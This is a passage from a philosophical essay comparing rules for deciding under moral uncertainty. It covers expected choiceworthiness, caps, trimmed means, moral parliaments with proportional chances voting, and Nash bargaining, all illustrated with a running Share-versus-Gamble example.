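| 200 | 98% |
| 300 | 51% |
| 500 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| None | 0.08% |

A ceiling of 300 looks like a fair compromise only at this value of K. If K is 1,000, the same ceiling lets L determine the choice at about 1% credence. If K is 100,000, B determines the choice unless the principal is almost certain of L. A principal that set its ceiling using one estimate of the available resources would have to change it whenever the estimate changed. Otherwise, L would lose influence as there turned out to be more of what L values, which is the result Forethought finds absurd.

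Capping outcomes leaves even less room for adjustment. L ranks Gamble above Share only if K is less than about 1.9 times the ceiling, so when K is 10,000, the ceiling must be above roughly 5,100. But with a ceiling of 6,000, L already swamps B at 1% credence.

### Discounting improbable theories

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory also represents caution, but it does so by adjusting the weight given to probabilities while leaving the values unchanged. To evaluate a gamble, we start with the worst result and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. One function Buchak uses to illustrate risk aversion is r(p) = p². A coin toss that yields 10 units of utility or nothing is then worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, instead of 5.

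Baker points out that this can't prevent swamping if r gives some weight to every probability above zero. High enough stakes will make up for any weight, however small. In Baker's first example, squaring reduces the fanatical theory's probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion. A payoff of a million then no longer decides the choice, but one of slightly more than 50 billion does.

The same happens with Share and Gamble. If the principal applies r only to its uncertainty about which theory is true, its 1% credence in L gets the weight that MEC would give to a credence of 0.01%, so it takes Gamble once K exceeds 79,992. If it also applies r to the chance of winning control, it becomes more cautious because the weighting changes what L recommends, but L still determines the choice as K grows. The acceptance threshold then falls towards about 32%, the threshold of someone who is certain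 of L and has the same attitude to risk.

The principal could choose a function that reduces small enough probabilities to zero. Baker lists several objections to this. Yoaav Isaacs argues that such a rule treats a lottery with a tiny probability of doom and a near-certainty of a penny as though it were a penny. According to Petra Kosonen, discounting small probabilities either violates dominance or makes a person vulnerable to money pumps. Dominance is the principle that one should prefer an option that is better in some possible case and worse in none, and a money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves a person worse off for certain. Pietro Cibinel argues that discounting either fails to avoid fanaticism or produces circular preferences.

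Discounting moral theories also brings back the problem of how to count them. With a cutoff of 0.1%, a principal with 1% credence in L would take L into account. If it divided that credence equally among twenty versions of L, each would have 0.05% and it would ignore them all, even though they agree about Share and Gamble. A cutoff high enough to exclude L at 1% would also be hard to defend, because people sensibly insure against less likely losses.

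### Trimming extreme values

Researchers who design rules for artificial agents may want an agent to take account of the moral views found in a society, with each theory's credence representing the share of people who hold it. MEC could then let a theory with very few supporters direct the agent's behaviour. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines the democratic reason for including many views.

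In a paper first posted in 2023, Szabo and colleagues aimed to give fanaticism a mathematical definition, which they said it had lacked. They treat moral uncertainty as a case of social welfare aggregation, with theories in the place of individuals. A social welfare functional is a rule that combines everyone's numerical evaluations of the options into a single ranking. They define fanaticism as a property of such rules, so the charge applies to MEC itself and not to any particular moral theory.

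They propose two non-fanatical alternatives, choosing the option with the highest k-trimmed mean or the one with the highest median. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. A median is the middle value. For moral theories, we can weight the values by credence, so that trimming 5% removes the values at each end that account for 5% of the principal's credence.

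Trimming handles both of Baker's examples well. It removes the fanatical theory's million, because that value has a weight of only one in 100,000. If we trim 10% from each end in the second example, the totals are 48,750 and 5,125, so the tenfold difference in stakes still counts. The median fails in that example because it is zero for the first option and 10,000 for the second, so it favours the slightly more probable theory, as the cap did. The median also recommends lying in the case of the Kantian and the utilitarian, however terrible the lie is on the Kantian view.

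For Share and Gamble, trimming 5% from each end removes L's values entirely if the principal has 1% credence in L, so the principal takes Share however large K is. But when K is 10,000, the recommendation switches to Gamble once credence in L passes about 5.07%, because the 0.07 percentage points left after trimming outweigh B. Trimming therefore protects B only against theories whose credence is below the chosen fraction. It also ignores a 4% chance that an action is monstrous, which anyone who thinks we should avoid serious moral risks will find hard to accept. The median avoids the sudden switch at 5%, but with only two theories it follows the more probable one.

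Two members of the group later returned to MEC and adjusted the credences. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Society gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, and the robot lacks the computing power to predict this reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 for that option, then rescale the credences so that they add up to 1. This lowers utilitarianism's credence to about 0.13 for saving the insulin but leaves it at 0.6 for saving the patient.

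Using different credences for different options can lead the rule to choose an option that every theory ranks below another. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, one theory values saving the insulin at 1 and saving the patient at 0, while a second values them at 4 and 3. After the adjustment, the insulin scores 2.2 and the patient 2.61, because the second theory, which assigns higher values, has much more weight when the robot evaluates saving the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not consider it a defect.

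They leave the effect on fanaticism to further research. Their multipliers are always above zero, so an adjusted credence is never zero. If the principal multiplied its 1% credence in L by 0.1 for both Share and Gamble, the K needed to favor Gamble would rise from 792 to 7,920, so L would still decide the choice when K is 10,000.

### Measuring stakes by desire

Makins (2025) argues in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that MEC averages the wrong quantities. Decision theory usually concerns how people can best satisfy their own preferences, but MEC takes its values directly from moral theories. MEC's defenders assume a morally conscientious agent, whose preferences match whichever theory she supposes to be true. Makins thinks that few people are like this, and that instrumental rationality (choosing suitable means to one's ends) doesn't require them to be.

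Makins proposes that the principal ask how much it would desire an option if a theory were true. In answering, the principal can weigh the theory's recommendation against self-interest and anything else it cares about. The principal then maximizes the same credence-weighted sum as under MEC, but with choiceworthiness replaced by d(A | T), the desirability of option A if theory T is true.

Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has 40% credence in an impartial theory that values a donation to the Malaria Consortium at 1,000 and a gift to her family at 10, and 60% credence in a theory that values the donation at 40 and the gift at 60. MEC favours the donation by 424 to 40. But suppose she would desire the donation at 60 and the gift at 50 if the impartial theory were true, and her desires would match the second theory's values if that theory were true.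 Weighted by her credences, her desires then favour the gift by 56 to 48, and Makins would not call choosing it irrational.

The proposal also makes it easier to compare theories. The principal no longer has to compare units of welfare with units of rights, only the strength of its own desires under different suppositions. This works even for a moral code such as the Ten Commandments, which assigns no numbers. Richard Bradley has objected that desires under different suppositions can't be compared. Makins replies that we make such comparisons with beliefs. For example, we can sensibly ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

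Whether this prevents swamping depends on what the principal would desire. For Share and Gamble, we can replace K with D, how strongly the principal would want total control rather than nothing if L were true, relative to how strongly it would want to reach B's ceiling if B were true. Suppose its desires would be proportional to resources if L were true and match B's values if B were true. Then its acceptance threshold is the one MEC gives when K equals D. A principal fully moved by L would have a D equal to the real K, so L would swamp B as before. If the principal's desires levelled off like Baker's function, the results would match those of a cap on outcomes, and it would refuse Gamble even if it were certain of L.

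Makins accepts that swamping can persist for people with extreme enough desires, but doesn't find this troubling. MEC exposes every rational agent with any credence in a high-stakes theory to swamping, whereas Makins's account exposes only people with particular desires. If someone would care that much, it isn't clear why her choices shouldn't reflect it. This answer is reasonable for a private person deciding how much to sacrifice for morality. It is less useful to a public body that wants to act on moral grounds alone, because such a body is still deciding how strongly it should respond to L.

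Another objection comes from motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate. On the weak version, they provide only some motivation. Makins thinks this is harmless, because the motivation to follow L need not be proportional to what is at stake according to L. On the strong version, moral judgments override every contrary motive, and Makins concedes that swamping then returns. But Makins suggests that someone who believes moral judgments have this power has little reason to mind if a high-stakes theory determines what she does.

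Sepielli earlier proposed measuring stakes by how strongly a person would be disposed to blame someone for an action if a given theory were true. MacAskill and colleagues object that a person might be too easy-going to blame anyone much under a demanding theory, or so depressed by the truth of some theory that all her dispositions weakened, and neither would change how much is at stake. This objection also bears on Makins's proposal, because a principal that would despair if L were true might give L little weight for reasons unrelated to L's merits. Makins can reply that desirability measures what a person wants and was never meant to measure moral stakes. A principal that avoids swamping by caring little about L can then be instrumentally rational, but Makins grants that it may still deserve moral criticism for what it wants and for the choices that follow.

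## Letting a moral parliament vote by proportional chances

Normalization and caps change the numbers that MEC adds up. A moral parliament replaces the adding with bargaining and voting, and gives each theory influence only in proportion to the principal's credence in it. Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, as a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. In his example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The parliament would mostly serve that person's own interests, but its utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in exchange for concessions on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

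Bostrom developed the idea with Toby Ord, and Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a more definite version, which they call proportional chances voting:

1. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the principal's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, a theory with 1% credence has one delegate. Smaller credences need a larger parliament.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can propose new options, agree to vote for a compromise, or trade votes on one motion for votes on another.
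3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

The last step is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random, so the procedure resembles a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen delegate's favourite option is imposed. But delegates in the parliament can make deals before the vote, so the ballot drawn may be for a compromise. The two procedures give the same result only when the delegates find no deal worth making.

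Delegates have a reason to bargain because every vote changes the chances. Under plurality voting, 51 delegates who agree can ignore the other 49. In the lottery, those 49 votes give a 49% chance to an outcome that the majority may dread, so the majority will make concessions to reduce that chance. The minority has the same reason to bargain.

How far the delegates shift their votes toward a compromise depends on how good it is for each side. In 2014, users of the forum LessWrong tried to formalize Bostrom's model in a thread called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One of them considered two theories that each rank the other's favourite option last and a third option, C, second. If C is 99% as good as each theory's favourite, everyone should vote for C. If C is only 1% better than the worst option on each theory, a 50/50 lottery between the favourites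 is better for both. Suppose instead that C achieves 90% of the possible gain on the first theory and 40% on the second. The delegates could then put two thirds of their votes on C and one third on the second theory's favourite, which gives both theories 60% of the possible gain in expectation.

A lottery can also pick an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore adopt an amendment from Bostrom's sketch. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the principal then takes the option with the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord stipulate that they don't know about the deception, which members of a real parliament would soon notice.

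### Share, Gamble and a compromise

At 1% credence in L, a parliament of 100 has one delegate for L and 99 for B. Suppose only Share and Gamble are available and the delegates make no deals. The lottery version picks Gamble 1% of the time, and the amended version picks Share by 99 votes to 1.

Neither result depends on K, because K doesn't affect how L ranks options or lotteries between them. If K rises, L's delegate has the same preferences and still has one vote, so L wouldn't gain or lose influence if the reachable universe turned out to be far larger.

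Multiplying a theory's stakes doesn't give it extra influence either. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, imagines 10% credence in contractualism and 0.1% in a version with all stakes multiplied by 100,000. In a parliament of 1,000 delegates, the original version has 100 and the amplified version has one.

A third option, Hedge, gives the principal a 10% chance of controlling everything and otherwise leaves it with 5%. Five percent is enough to reach B's ceiling, so Hedge is worth 1 on B whatever happens. On L it is worth 0.1K + 0.9 × 0.05K, or 0.145K.

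| | Value on L | Value on B |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.1K | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.2K | 0.2 |
| Hedge | 0.145K | 1 |
| Lottery with 99 votes for Share and 1 for Gamble | 0.101K | 0.992 |

Hedge is better than the lottery on both theories, so all 100 delegates can agree to vote for it. B's delegates get rid of the 1% chance of Gamble, and L's delegate gets 44% more than it could expect from the lottery. The agreement has to be binding, because once B's delegates have voted for Hedge, L's delegate would do slightly better by voting for Gamble. At this credence, MEC also picks Hedge if K is below 1,440 but switches to Gamble above that, while the parliament picks Hedge at every K.

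L's bargaining power does grow with the principal's credence in it. At 50% credence, an even lottery between Share and Gamble is worth 0.15K on L, so L's delegates would reject Hedge if the alternative were that lottery. They could insist on a riskier compromise, such as a 12% chance of controlling everything and an 88% chance of controlling 4%. This is worth about 0.155K on L and 0.82 on B, so it beats the lottery on both theories, as the lottery is worth only 0.6 on B.

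When no compromise is available, the parliament's insensitivity to K becomes a weakness. A contributor to the LessWrong thread imagines a single decision between two options, such as a choice on one's deathbed. On one theory, the first option is vastly worse than the second, while on a slightly more probable theory it is marginally better. Under the amended rule, the parliament chooses the first option, just as My Favourite Theory would. Newberry and Ord claim only that their approach is "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, and much of that sensitivity comes from deals across several decisions.

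### Why MEC tends to choose extremes

Newberry and Ord also argue that MEC has trouble recommending compromises. They plot each option with its value on one theory along one axis and its value on a second theory along the other. Options that MEC ranks equally lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the principal's credences and on how the theories' units compare. MEC chooses the first option this line touches as it slides in from the corner where both values are highest.

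For example, suppose one option is worth 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and another is worth 1 and 10. A compromise worth 5 on both lies below the line that joins them. Our sliding line touches one of the extremes first whatever its slope, so MEC never recommends this compromise, regardless of the credences and exchange rate. A compromise worth 6 on both lies above the joining line, but MEC picks it only if the first theory has between 44% and 56% of the total weight, which combines credence and exchange rate. Newberry and Ord find MEC's preference for the extremes hard to accept when each extreme is barely conscionable on one of the theories.

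Proportional chances voting doesn't fully escape the problem. An even lottery between the extremes is worth 5.5 on both theories, so risk-neutral delegates in equal numbers would also refuse the compromise worth 5. Every lottery between the extremes lies on the line joining them, and no option below that line is better than any of these lotteries on both theories. Delegates would choose an option below the line only if they were averse to risk or followed a different voting rule.

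Above the line, bargaining does help. Suppose the first theory has 90 delegates and the second has 10. If we treat the theories' units as equal, MEC picks the first theory's favourite. But one delegate from each side can agree to vote for the compromise worth 6. On either theory, this raises the combined value of their two votes from 10 + 1 = 11 to 6 + 6 = 12. If all ten of the second theory's delegates make such a deal, the first theory's favourite has 80 votes and the compromise has 20, and the lottery has a higher expected value on both theories.

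### Delegates who misunderstand the rule

Under the amended rule, that last deal changes nothing, because the first theory's favourite has the most votes and the principal chooses it for certain with or without the deal. Newberry and Ord say the amendment still resists the tyranny of the majority, but it protects a minority only if the compromise wins the most votes.

Hedge passes this test at 1% credence in L because it involves no loss on B. If the bolder compromise were the only one available, L's delegate could persuade at most three of B's delegates to support it. Each of them would give up 0.176 on B by leaving Share, while the gain on B from L's delegate leaving Gamble would be 0.624. Share would then win by 96 votes to 4.

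The amendment can also leave a theory worse off for having bargained. In the mixed case from the LessWrong thread, C has two thirds of the votes, so it wins outright. The second theory gets 40% of its possible gain, less than the 50% its delegates could have expected from an even lottery without a deal. They agreed to the deal only because they were mistaken about the rule and expected 60%.

A third problem appears in Newberry and Ord's own main example. Kira is choosing dinner, and divides her credence between four views:

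| View | Credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only humans matter | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter, clams hardly do | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| Animal Welfare: pigs and clams both matter | 10% | Lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry. The delegates for the last three views would bargain against the pie, those for Animal Welfare would bargain against the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. But Kira would enjoy the curry least, so it is the worst option on Human Welfare, and that view's 40 delegates would agree to it only in return for a concession on another decision.

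Suppose the delegates reach no deal, and those for No Pork vote with those for Animal Welfare. The pie then has 40 votes, and the linguine and the curry have 30 each. Under the amended rule Kira eats the pie, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong. The pie's opponents could have stopped this by uniting behind either of the other dishes. They see no need to, because they believe the pie has a 40% chance whether they split their 60 votes or unite them.

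The same thing could happen to a principal with 20% credence in L and 16% in each of five bounded theories that favour slightly different versions of Share. If the bounded theories' delegates don't coordinate, Gamble wins with 20 votes. Newberry and Ord point out that delegates vote as individuals, so it shouldn't matter whether 90 of them support one theory or ten versions of it. This is true when the versions favour the same option, but if they disagree even slightly, the result can depend on how theories are counted, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

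Contributors to the LessWrong thread suggested putting only two options to each vote, in which case the pie would lose to either alternative by 60 to 40. They also suggested approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable. Another proposal was to eliminate options in rounds, with delegates who forget each round before the next. But each of these changes gives up the simple rule that the option with the most single votes wins.

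The rules of negotiation need more detail. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates, but he didn't fully define blackmail or say how to set the agenda. Davis asks how hard delegates should bargain, since real politics includes both coalition partners who nearly always settle and terrorists who reject anything less than total victory. Another LessWrong user described a problem discussed at two workshops on AI. If an AI system takes its values from a parliament and is designing a more powerful successor, a majority can vote for a successor that represents only the majority's values. The workshop participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this.

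### A voting cycle

Restricting each vote to two options can lead the parliament in a circle, as narrow normalization can. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Suppose that the principal has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. Bargaining can't help within any one of these pairwise votes, because there is no third option to compromise on.

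The lottery version has a milder form of the problem. It gives each of these winners a two-thirds chance instead of certainty, so the principal is still more likely than not to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Newberry and Ord call this intransitivity a major theoretical defect. They add that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting it, and cite Nick Beckstead's 2013 argument that every approach to factual uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. With credence only in L and B, the principal can't fall into this cycle, because whichever theory has more delegates wins every two-way vote on which the theories disagree.

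### The Rethink Priorities tool

Newberry and Ord observe that other rules for moral uncertainty are also parliaments of a kind. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. Under MEC, delegates score every option and the one with the highest total wins, with no deals or strategic voting. The same delegates can therefore decide the same question under many different rules. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises on charitable giving, has built software to compare the results.

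Users of its Moral Parliament Tool fill a parliament with worldviews, each of which gives weights from 0 to 1 to considerations such as the welfare of animals or of future people. The tool also describes 19 imaginary charitable projects by the size of their effects and by who or what benefits. It multiplies these figures by a worldview's weights to calculate how good each project is on that worldview, then adjusts for the worldview's attitude to risk. Finally, it divides a budget according to the rule the user selects. A weight of 1 means full importance on every worldview, so the tool assumes the common unit that MEC needs.

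Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, describe eight rules, none of which is proportional chances voting. The closest is the "moral marketplace", under which each worldview spends a share of the budget equal to its share of the delegates. In one test, six equally represented worldviews, including a utilitarian and a libertarian one, divide a grant between five projects against COVID-19. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, the rules give these results:

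| Rule | Allocation |
|---|---|
| MEC | Everything to research on a new vaccine |
| Borda voting (more points for higher ranks) | Everything to outreach for existing vaccines |
| Approval voting | Divided between vaccine research and outreach |
| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends one sixth; mask mandates get nothing |
| Maximin (best result for the least satisfied worldview) | Nearly even across all five projects |
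| My Favourite Theory | No result, because all six worldviews tie |

MEC gives everything to research because two of the six worldviews favour it so strongly. Even under approval voting, only half the delegates approved the winning allocation. If we assume instead that each project's returns diminish, MEC gives only a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects, according to Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*.

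In another example, Rethink Priorities scored charities using moral weights from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and then using alternative weights that count increases in income ten times as much. MiracleFeet, which treats club foot, scores 1,299 on GiveWell's weights, and Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families, scores 826. On the income-focused weights, Heifer scores 8,183 and MiracleFeet 3,633. Because the gap between the charities is much larger on the income-focused weights, MEC favours Heifer once credence in those weights passes about 9%, before diminishing returns set in. A majority vote between the two sets of weights would favour Heifer only if that credence passed 50%.

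Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Based on a 2019 survey, it gave two thirds of the delegates to forms of utilitarianism. A quarter of these delegates represented negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. The parliament chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Under My Favourite Theory, it favoured preventing catastrophes. Under MEC, it divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, and under ranked-choice voting, it gave all the money to shrimp welfare. It spread the money much more widely under approval voting, the marketplace and Nash bargaining, in which delegates for different worldviews agree on spending that improves on what they would achieve separately.

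The rules also differ in how they respond to new estimates of a project's effects. When Rethink Priorities increased the scale of a hypothetical campaign for laws against existential threats tenfold, MEC and Nash bargaining switched to favouring it, but approval voting did not. Unlike an increase in K, this change makes one project better relative to the others, so it can change what a worldview's delegates want.

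Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, found that the choice of rule could matter more than the choice of moral theories. With the same credences and the same facts, each of the three cause areas got at least 75% of the budget under some rule, and in some cases nearly all of it. Adding one project on pest control to a list of nine substantially changed the Borda result. Approval voting requires a cutoff for how good an allocation must be before delegates approve it, and Davis sees no natural place to set that cutoff.

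Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a Cross-Cause Fund in May that combines six rules. According to its *Methodology*, each rule allocates the whole budget, which the model assumes to be $200 million, and the fund averages the allocations, weighted by its credence in each rule. This limits swamping when a budget can be divided. If MEC has 30% of the credence, a high-stakes theory that dictates MEC's allocation directs 30% of the money through MEC. A principal choosing between Share and Gamble can't average them unless an option like Hedge is also available.

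## Dividing resources by bargaining between theories

The moral parliament model does not specify which deals its delegates would make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the vote and use a formula from economics to determine the deals. In a bargaining problem, every party can do better by reaching an agreement than by failing to reach one, but the parties prefer different agreements. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for which agreement they should reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of this rule to moral theories, giving a theory more bargaining power the higher its credence.

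### The Nash solution

The model starts from a set of options, which includes every lottery over the basic ones. Each theory must rank lotteries by expected choiceworthiness, so the model excludes theories that treat risk in some other way. It also needs a disagreement point, the outcome if the theories reach no agreement. An option's gain on a theory is its value on that theory minus the value of the disagreement point. With credence p in one theory and 1 − p in another, the Nash solution is the option with the highest value of

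(gain on theory 1)^p × (gain on theory 2)^(1 − p)

among the options that are no worse than disagreement on either theory.

Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so the best option stays the best. The rule therefore needs no common unit, and K has no effect on it. Dividing a theory's credence between two identical copies also has no effect, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

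Nash bargaining tends to favour compromises. Suppose three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, and disagreement is worth zero on both. The Nash solution is the middle option whenever credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. MEC gives the same answer if the two theories' numbers share a unit, but if the second theory's unit is ten times larger, MEC picks that theory's favourite at equal credence.

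The disagreement point is harder to settle. When people negotiate, they can usually identify what will happen if the talks fail, but moral theories bargain only metaphorically. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose whichever disagreement point gives the most satisfactory rule, and they list several candidates. One assigns each theory the lowest value it gives any available option. These values may come from different options, so the point need not correspond to anything that could happen. Another is the random dictator lottery. The disagreement point could also be fixed in advance, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons.

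### Share and Gamble

If Share and Gamble are the only basic options, an agreement is a lottery that picks Gamble with some probability g. Take each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point. That is Share on L, worth 0.1K, and Gamble on B, worth 0.2. The gain is then 0.1K × g on L and 0.8 × (1 − g) on B, and the product to maximize is

(0.1K × g)^p × (0.8 × (1 − g))^(1 − p)

This is highest when g equals p, which gives the random dictator lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the result holds whenever two theories rank two options in opposite orders and disagreement gives each theory its worst outcome. At 1% credence in L, the principal takes Gamble with 1% probability, whatever K is.

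The lottery changes with the disagreement point. If disagreement leaves the principal with nothing, the gains are 0.1K × (1 + g) on L and 1 − 0.8g on B. The best g is then 2.25p − 1, or 0 if that is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1.

| Credence in L | Chance of Gamble if disagreement is each theory's worst outcome | Chance of Gamble if disagreement leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
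| 90% | 90% | 100% |

Share does better in the last column at low and moderate credences because, compared with having nothing, it provides half of the possible gain under L and all of it under B.

If we add Hedge, the option with a 10% chance of controlling everything and a 90% chance of controlling 5%, it dominates Share, because it is as good on B and better on L. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome among all three options, the Nash solution is Hedge for certain at any credence in L below 45%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting the disagreement point, which protects the bargain from irrelevant options. But the worst remaining option on L is then Hedge itself, and the solution changes from the safe compromise of Hedge for certain to a lottery between Hedge and Gamble, with a 1% chance of Gamble at 1% credence in L.

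### When a low-credence theory still prevails

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person. Under MEC, even a very small credence that insects can suffer may commit her to spending nearly all her time and money on them. If she has two options and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the Nash rule gives helping insects only a probability equal to that credence.

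The rule is not completely immune to fanaticism, though. Suppose theory 1 has high credence p₁ and favours option a, while theory 2 has low credence p₂ and favours option b. The Nash solution is b for certain if

p₂/p₁ > (loss on theory 1 from b instead of a ÷ gain on theory 1 from b over disagreement) × (gain on theory 2 from b over disagreement ÷ gain on theory 2 from b instead of a)

This can happen when disagreement is far worse than b on theory 1 but not much worse than b on theory 2. Theory 1 then has a weak bargaining position, because it has much more to lose without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether real cases meet this condition, because they are unsure what the disagreement point should be.

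For Gamble, the right-hand side is 8 if disagreement leaves the principal with nothing. It is at least 8 if disagreement is any other lottery over how much the principal controls, because B values each such lottery at least as highly as the average share of resources it provides. The Nash solution is therefore to choose Gamble with certainty only if credence in L is above about 89%.

But L can have a large influence at much lower credence. Suppose disagreement would leave the principal with a 15% chance of controlling everything and an 85% chance of controlling nothing. This is worth 0.15K on L, which is better than Share, so any agreement must give Gamble at least an even chance. At 1% credence in L, the Nash solution gives Gamble a 50.6% chance. A principal could avoid this result by choosing another disagreement point, but would need a reason other than disliking the result.

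### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin for it

Many people who are unsure which cause matters most want to divide their money. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, James has a fixed budget and can fund work on poverty or on animal welfare. On one theory he takes seriously, animal suffering counts for little and the money does far more good if spent on poverty. On the other, it does far more good if spent on animal welfare. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, then under MEC he should give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Under the Nash solution, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, he would divide the budget in proportion to his credences.

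However, the same rule is indifferent between dividing the budget and flipping a coin, weighted by James's credences, to decide which theory gets all of it. If he has 50% credence in each theory, half the budget and a 50% chance of the whole budget have the same expected value according to each theory, so the products are equal.

Maximizing the Nash product is risk-averse about which theory is true, but not about ordinary chances. It is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm penalizes unequal gains across theories, but each gain is already an average over ordinary chances, so it does not penalize risk within a theory. For example, suppose two theories have equal credence and disagreement is worth zero on both. An option with an expected value of 1.5 on each theory has a product of 1.5, and one with expected values of 2 and 1 has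 a product of about 1.41. The rule selects the first even if it is a coin toss between 2 and 1 on each theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash rule. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin, so the rule doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting. The rule can also rate an action that might turn out very well or very badly on every theory as highly as one that is safe on every theory. They conclude that MEC handles the case better, and that either value isn't linear in money or splitting isn't better than giving everything to one cause.

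One could reply that if many donors tossed weighted coins, their total spending would be divided in roughly the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a separate problem, coordination between donors.

The objection is strongest when both theories are linear, and it is weaker here because B is not. If the principal holds 10% of all resources, splitting that 10% evenly between L's use and B's is as good according to L as a coin toss that gives one theory the whole 10%, and it is better according to B. The Nash rule therefore ranks the split above the coin toss.

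### Dividing everything between L's use and B's use

Suppose the principal controls all resources, and resources have value on each theory only when put to that theory's preferred use. Let b be the fraction that goes to B's use, and let disagreement be worth zero on both theories. As long as b is at most 5%, the product to maximize is

(K × (1 − b))^p × (20 × b)^(1 − p)

If B had no ceiling, the best b would be 1 − p, which divides resources in proportion to credence. But giving B's use more than 5% of resources adds no value on B and reduces the value on L. So when credence in L is below 95%, B's use gets 5% of all resources and L's use gets 95%, which brings B to its ceiling and L to 95% of its maximum. When credence in L is above 95%, B's use gets a fraction equal to the credence in B, for instance 1% when credence in L is 99%.

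At 1% credence in L, MEC recommends the same division as Nash bargaining until K reaches 1,980. Above that value of K, MEC gives B's use nothing, while the Nash division stays the same. The Nash division achieves 95% of the possible value on L and all the possible value on B. If the principal holds only a tenth of all resources, the Nash division gives each use 5% of all resources when credence in L is below 50%.

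Forethought imagines a similar arrangement between groups of people. One group has fairly common-sense values and builds its preferred society in the Milky Way. Another group, made up of total utilitarians, settles all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future that is nearly as good as possible by its own standards, and Forethought thinks trade might produce this result even if one group is much smaller than the other.

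Bargaining offers smaller gains when both theories are linear. Forethought compares two people who want to promote the worship of different gods with a third who mainly cares about the environment. The two worshippers have similar values but may have little to offer each other, while either could make a good deal with the environmentalist. If two linear theories need the same resources for incompatible uses, the Nash rule with zero as the disagreement point just divides the resources in proportion to credence.

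Groups can also make threats. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. Such threats could make bargaining harmful overall. A principal bargaining only among its own theories can rule out threats by fixing the disagreement point in advance, but real groups may try to change that point.

### Giving each theory its own share

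In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, because it is indifferent between splitting resources and tossing a coin for them, and because its result depends on whether related decisions go into one bargain or several. Their published version (2024) leaves the question open. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote its conclusion that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC, and defend their own bargaining rule.

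They start from the intuition that a donor who is unsure between two theories should give each theory's favoured charity a share equal to her credence in that theory. They call this Proportionality and note that it seems to guide billions of dollars of giving, including grants by Open Philanthropy. Proportionality rarely follows from MEC. Suppose a donor has 60% credence that deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse. If the units are comparable, each percentage point of her money moved to deworming raises expected choiceworthiness by 0.8, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming.

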